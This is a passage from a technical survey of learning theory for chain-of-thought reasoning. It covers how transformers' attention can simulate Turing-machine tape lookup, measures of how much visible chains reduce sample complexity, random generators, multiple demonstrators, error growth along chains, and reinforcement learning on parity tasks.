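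Machines with S states have (6S)^(3S) possible tables, so the learner needs on the order of (S log S + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Filling in the table takes time polynomial in the length of the chains. The class also covers programs written for an ordinary computer model, since a Turing machine can simulate such a program with a number of states close to the program's length and a polynomial increase in running time. The class therefore meets all three aims.

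The bound on examples also holds when the chains are hidden, but the learner can no longer read the table's entries directly from the examples. A machine with ten states has about 10⁵³ possible tables, far too many to try. A general shortcut is unlikely, because the table of a machine with enough states can encode a threshold circuit, so the cryptographic argument applies here too.

### How attention arises

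The string contains only the history of steps, so the generator has to reconstruct what is on the tape to predict the next token. It uses the whole string to add up all past moves, which gives the head's position, and to find the symbol most recently written there. Joshi and colleagues show that both operations are forms of attention, the mechanism a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) uses to combine information from different places in a text.

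In attention, each position in the string has a key and a value, and the position doing the reading has a query. The mechanism scores each key by its inner product with the query. The version used here, hard attention, returns the value whose key scores highest, or the average of their values if several keys tie for highest.

The generator computes the sum of moves with uniform attention, which scores all keys the same and so averages over the whole string. Suppose the parity machine has taken two steps on the input 10. The prompt contains three moves to the right and the chain contains two to the left, so the average over the five tokens is 1/5. To recover the sum, the generator divides this by the average of a second quantity, which is 1 for the special first token and 0 for all others. That average is one divided by the number of tokens, also 1/5. The ratio is 1, so the head is at cell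 1, the first cell of the input.

For the lookup, the query contains the head's current position p, and the key of token j contains the position pⱼ where that token wrote its symbol. The score is −2(p − pⱼ)² − 1/j, which is an inner product once the square is multiplied out. The special first token always scores −1. In the example the scores are:

| Token | Cell written | Symbol | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
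| 1 | 0 | blank | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −8.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −2.2 |

Token 2 has the highest score, so the machine reads a 1, as it does at step 3 of the chain above. If several tokens had written at cell 1, the term 1/j would give the latest one the highest score. If none had, all of them would score below −2, and the first token would have the highest score and return a blank.

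All the other operations, including the lookup in the transition table, happen at a single position, and small feedforward networks can do them. Alternating such networks with attention gives the basic design of a transformer. Practical transformers use a smooth version of hard attention, which makes numerical precision a concern. After a thousand tokens, the scores of two consecutive writes to the same cell differ by only about one millionth.

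The generator can avoid uniform attention if the chain spells out the head's absolute position in binary instead of recording moves. It can then compute the next position from the last few tokens, but the chain is longer and the network's size and depth grow with log T. The generator still needs the lookup, which Joshi and colleagues consider fundamental to universal computation. They show that attention is a natural way to implement this universal class, but they do not prove that every such class needs it.

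Their learning guarantee also does not apply to a transformer trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. The theorem assumes a fixed procedure for reading the tape, so the learner fills in only the transition table, whereas a transformer would have to learn both. Magen and colleagues point out that gradient descent can fit the data for a single repeated threshold with visible chains, because that problem is convex and has no poor local solutions to get stuck in. Nobody has shown that gradient descent can also fit the data for the attention construction.

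Several earlier papers, including one by Merrill and Sabharwal in 2023, had used similar constructions to prove that transformers can simulate Turing machines. They took the transformer as given and looked for weights that would make it simulate a Turing machine. Joshi and colleagues started instead from the three aims and arrived at attention when they worked out how a generator could read the tape.

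## How far the theory reaches language models

The theorems assume that a single deterministic generator from a known class produced every training chain, and that each prompt has one correct chain and answer. Language models learn from text by many authors, choose their tokens at random, and are often trained on rewards for the final answer alone. Joshi and colleagues list several of these gaps as open problems, and later work has partly addressed some of them.

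### Imitating an expert

Joshi and colleagues describe their model as a special case of behavioural cloning, in which a learner watches an expert act and tries to imitate it. Here the expert's situation is the string so far, and its action is the next token. The reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the last token is right for the prompt.

Behavioural cloning always assumes that the learner sees the expert's actions, so it covers chain-of-thought learning but not end-to-end learning. The bound of order log|F| for visible chains is a special case of a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra on behavioural cloning. Much of that result deals with experts who act at random and whose rewards the learner never sees. Joshi and colleagues could leave this out because a deterministic chain ends in the correct answer, so the learner can see what earns the reward.

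Both theories assume that the expert belongs to the learner's class. Joshi and colleagues call the agnostic case, where the class may contain no member that fits the data, a major challenge. They also leave open how to define chain-of-thought learning in that case.

### How much a chain reveals

For a finite class, the bound of order log|F| is the same with and without chains, although a chain usually contains more information than an answer. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure the difference. For each other member of the class, they take the probability that it and the target produce the same chain and answer on a random prompt. The negative logarithm of this probability is large if the chains usually differ. The CoT information at error level ε is the smallest such value among members whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of prompts.

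If the CoT information is I, each of these members fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−mI). So (log|F| + log(1/δ))/I examples are enough, where the usual bound has ε in place of I. Since I is never smaller than ε, visible chains cannot increase the number of examples needed when the data are realizable. The ratio I/ε estimates how many answer-only examples one worked example can replace.

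The sixteen two-bit rules show how much this depends on the permitted error. Suppose 1% of prompts end in 00, and 33% end in each of 11, 10 and 01. The target again outputs 0 after 11 and 1 otherwise. Any four-token chain rules out every other rule except possibly exclusive or, which gives wrong answers only on prompts ending in 00. If the learner may err on 5% of prompts, exclusive or is acceptable, so the CoT information is infinite and one chain suffices. With answers only, one example may not be enough, because the rule that always outputs 1 is wrong on 33% of prompts but has a 67% chance of fitting any given example. If the permitted error is 0.5%, the learner needs a prompt ending in 00 to rule out exclusive or as well. The answer to such a prompt distinguishes the two rules as well as the chain does, so the CoT information is only about 0.01.

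Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and change state according to a fixed table. The answer was whether the machine finished in a particular state, and the chain listed the states it had passed through. They drew a target automaton at random, generated random strings of ten symbols, and had the learner pick at random an automaton that fit the data. Over 500 trials, visible chains reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The theory predicted a factor of about 600 for reaching zero error. The predicted gain grew with the length of the input, because a longer run uses more of the table. When the learner saw only the first part of each chain, it still got most of the information.

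A second simulation used linear thresholds on the last eight bits, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, run for sixteen steps. The predicted gain was 6 and the observed gain was about 5. The measure was accurate in both simulations, but the gains differ by a factor of about 100, so neither shows how much chains would help a language model. Both classes were small enough for a computer to find every member that fit the data.

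Training on chains can do harm in the agnostic case. Suppose the class contains a function that gets every answer right, but the teacher writes the steps in a notation that no function in the class uses. Every function then gets every chain wrong, so a learner that minimizes errors on whole chains may pick one that gives wrong answers. It would do better to ignore the chains. Altabaa and colleagues therefore define a second measure for the agnostic case, the smallest excess error on chains, relative to the best member of the class, among members whose excess error on answers is at least ε. The number of examples in their bound grows with one over the square of this measure, which is zero in the example above. They have no matching lower bound, so a better learner might need fewer examples.

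### Random generation

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and usually samples from these probabilities. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the learning model to generators that sample binary tokens in this way. The learner must now predict the probability that the final token is 1. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using the predicted probability instead of the true one. A visible chain is less informative than in the original model because each step shows one random draw, not the probability used to draw it.

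In the deterministic theory, full chains make learning about as easy as learning a single token. This fails for random generators in general. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that chain-of-thought learning to error ε needs no more examples than learning one step to error ε/T, and that for some classes it needs about that many. Hiding the steps then adds a further cost:

m_e2e(ε) ≤ C · (T/ε) · (1 + m_CoT(cε))

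Here m_e2e and m_CoT are the sample complexities without and with visible chains, and C and c are constants. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the factor T/ε is 10,000, and some classes attain it up to a constant. Without the change from ε to cε, no general bound exists, because for some classes the ratio of m_e2e to m_CoT exceeds any chosen multiple of T/ε. But those classes are built around one particular value of ε, so they are weak evidence about natural ones. For finite classes, order log|F|/ε examples still suffice with or without visible chains.

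Doron-Arad and colleagues also studied random linear thresholds, which use the logistic function to turn a weighted sum of the last d bits into a probability. For chains of length d², up to logarithmic factors, d/ε examples suffice when the steps are visible, and d²/ε are necessary when they are not. Training on visible chains takes polynomial time, but training without the steps is intractable if learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, the learner sees examples whose labels are sometimes wrong and must predict whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s.

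In the proof, a logistic generator computes such a parity. If three of the subset's five bits are 1, the chain begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last step alternately adds and subtracts these tokens, and the result, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, means that the number of 1s is odd. The generator then outputs the parity with a fixed probability of error. So the gap in computation between visible and hidden steps does not require a deterministic generator.

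### Many correct answers and many correct chains

A mathematics problem can have millions of acceptable written solutions, and a model needs to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), Joshi, Li and colleagues, including Srebro, drop the assumption that the learner's class contains the demonstrator. They assume only that a known class R contains the rule for judging answers, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They argue that this setting describes supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a language model learns from example responses.

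The standard method at that stage is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the demonstrated responses the highest probability. It works when the demonstrator comes from a small class, but it can fail when only R is small. Suppose R contains two marking schemes, the true one and one that accepts everything. A model that memorizes the training answers and writes nonsense elsewhere has the highest possible likelihood, and the lenient scheme accepts its answers. A learner that looks for answers acceptable under both schemes avoids this failure.

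For the general case, Joshi, Li and their co-authors give a learner that needs on the order of log|R|/ε examples if the demonstrations are always correct, however many correct answers there are. If R consists of all settings of a network with N parameters of 32 bits each, log|R| is at most 32N. But the analysis treats a whole response as a single choice, so it does not use the response's steps or explain what a chain of thought contributes.

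Learning can also be harder when the training data contains different correct chains for the same answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives the example of MathInstruct, a training set assembled from 13 smaller ones, in which some solutions are prose and others are computer programs. In the paper's first model, each generator supplies chains for its own part of the prompts, and the learner is told which generator wrote each chain. The learner can therefore fit a predictor to each generator, but it may be unable to tell which predictor to use on a new prompt. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee any constant error below one half, even with only two linear-threshold generators.

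The hardness goes away if the learner may give one response per generator and gets credit when any is right, or if it can choose adaptively which chains to collect. In the adaptive case, the number of chains it needs from each generator does not depend on ε. In a second model, where the learner receives an unlabelled mixture, a small set of chains from one generator can be enough for efficient learning when a far larger mixture is not. The paper presents this as a reason for the effort developers put into filtering worked solutions and rewriting them in a uniform style.

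### Errors that grow along the chain

A model that is slightly wrong at each step may drift far from the right chain. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, weigh this risk against the benefit of smaller steps. They treat a chain as a series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier questions and answers. For instance, a model trained only on additions, multiplications by 10 and products of single digits can find 7 × 26 by computing 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

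The error of the final answer is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error on the last question when all the earlier steps are right. The chain helps if it leads to questions like those in training, because this term is then small. The second is the change in the final answer when the model's own mistakes alter the later questions. It depends on φ, which limits how much a change in a question changes the model's answer, and δ, which limits how much changes in earlier questions and answers change the next question.

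If φδ is below 1, the accumulated error usually stays bounded, though it can grow exponentially if δ is above 1. If φδ equals 1, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if φδ is above 1, it grows exponentially. For a chain of 101 questions, the amplification factor is about 10 at φδ = 0.9, 100 at φδ = 1, and 138,000 at φδ = 1.1. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) finds a similar pattern for squared error, which grows quadratically if mistakes go uncorrected and exponentially if later steps magnify them.

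These results are compatible with bounds that do not grow with T, because those bounds limit the chance of a first mistake, and drift can only begin after one. Zhang and colleagues start from a model that may be slightly wrong on every question. They also take the procedure for generating questions as given, whereas a language model has to learn that procedure too.

### Rewards for final answers

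Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers has produced strong reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. This is consistent with the theorem that end-to-end learning is intractable in the worst case, because the theorem concerns a learner that has only prompts and answers and must succeed for every target in the class. Reasoning models begin reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large body of text, some of which contains worked solutions. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* also describes reinforcement learning as building on this earlier training. Joshi and colleagues suggest extending their framework to data that the same generator produced on other tasks, but they do not do so.

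In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues tested this explanation by training transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits. A fraction p of the training sequences included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. With p = 0.25, and always choosing the most likely next token, the models still did no better than guessing after training on roughly ten million sequences. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised accuracy to 100%, and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

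During pretraining, the models had learned to write correct chains, but they wrote them only a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. When sampling at random, they were therefore right in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of cases. Always choosing the most likely token hid this ability. The first token of a chain is the first input bit, and a one-token guess matches it half the time. If a model writes a chain with probability p, then after that token it is more likely to stop than to continue when (1 − p)/2 is greater than p, that is, when p is below 1/3. The experiments showed a threshold at about this value.

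Reinforcement learning raises p above the threshold. If training keeps only correct responses, it keeps all the chains but only half the guesses, so the ratio of chains to guesses doubles in each round. Starting from p = 0.25, one round changes the ratio from 1:3 to 2:3 and raises p to 0.4. Starting from p = 0.01, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. For a simpler model made of linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, and that training takes polynomial time unless chains are exponentially rare.

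The proof does not strictly cover rewards for the final answer alone, because its reward checks the whole response and accepts either a fully correct chain or a correct bare answer. The experiments succeeded with final-answer rewards, although one of the three algorithms became unstable at high sampling temperatures. Parity is also an easier target than those in the hardness theorem, because an algorithm that solves linear equations can find it quickly, even though neural networks struggle to learn it from answers. The experiments show how rewards for answers can make a model use a method it already has, but they do not test whether such rewards can lead a model to a method absent from its training data.

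The experiment also does not settle how few chains are enough. Joshi and colleagues ask how few chains make learning tractable when answers without steps are unlimited. In this experiment, 2.5 million of the ten million sequences were chains, so they were a minority but far from scarce. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on versions of two standard sets of mathematics problems that mixed long and short solutions.

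### Longer chains than in training

Joshi and colleagues' guarantees all cover new prompts from the training distribution and a fixed chain length T. They expect time invariance to help in studying longer chains, since the same rule applies at every step, but they don't prove any results for longer chains.

The parity machine of the previous section shows that such a result would require the short chains to use every part of the rule that the long ones need. The chains for 101 and 10 fill the machine's whole transition table, so a learner that has seen them will be right on inputs of any length, given enough steps. If all the training inputs have one bit, no chain shows what the machine does when it reads a 0 or a 1 in state 2, so the learner may fill those two entries with anything. It will be right on one-bit inputs but may fail on two-bit ones, however many examples it has seen.

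This is not enough for a transformer, which must also learn to read the tape. If it learns to do this from chains of limited length, it may read accurately when the tape has 100 tokens but pick the wrong token when it has 10,000.
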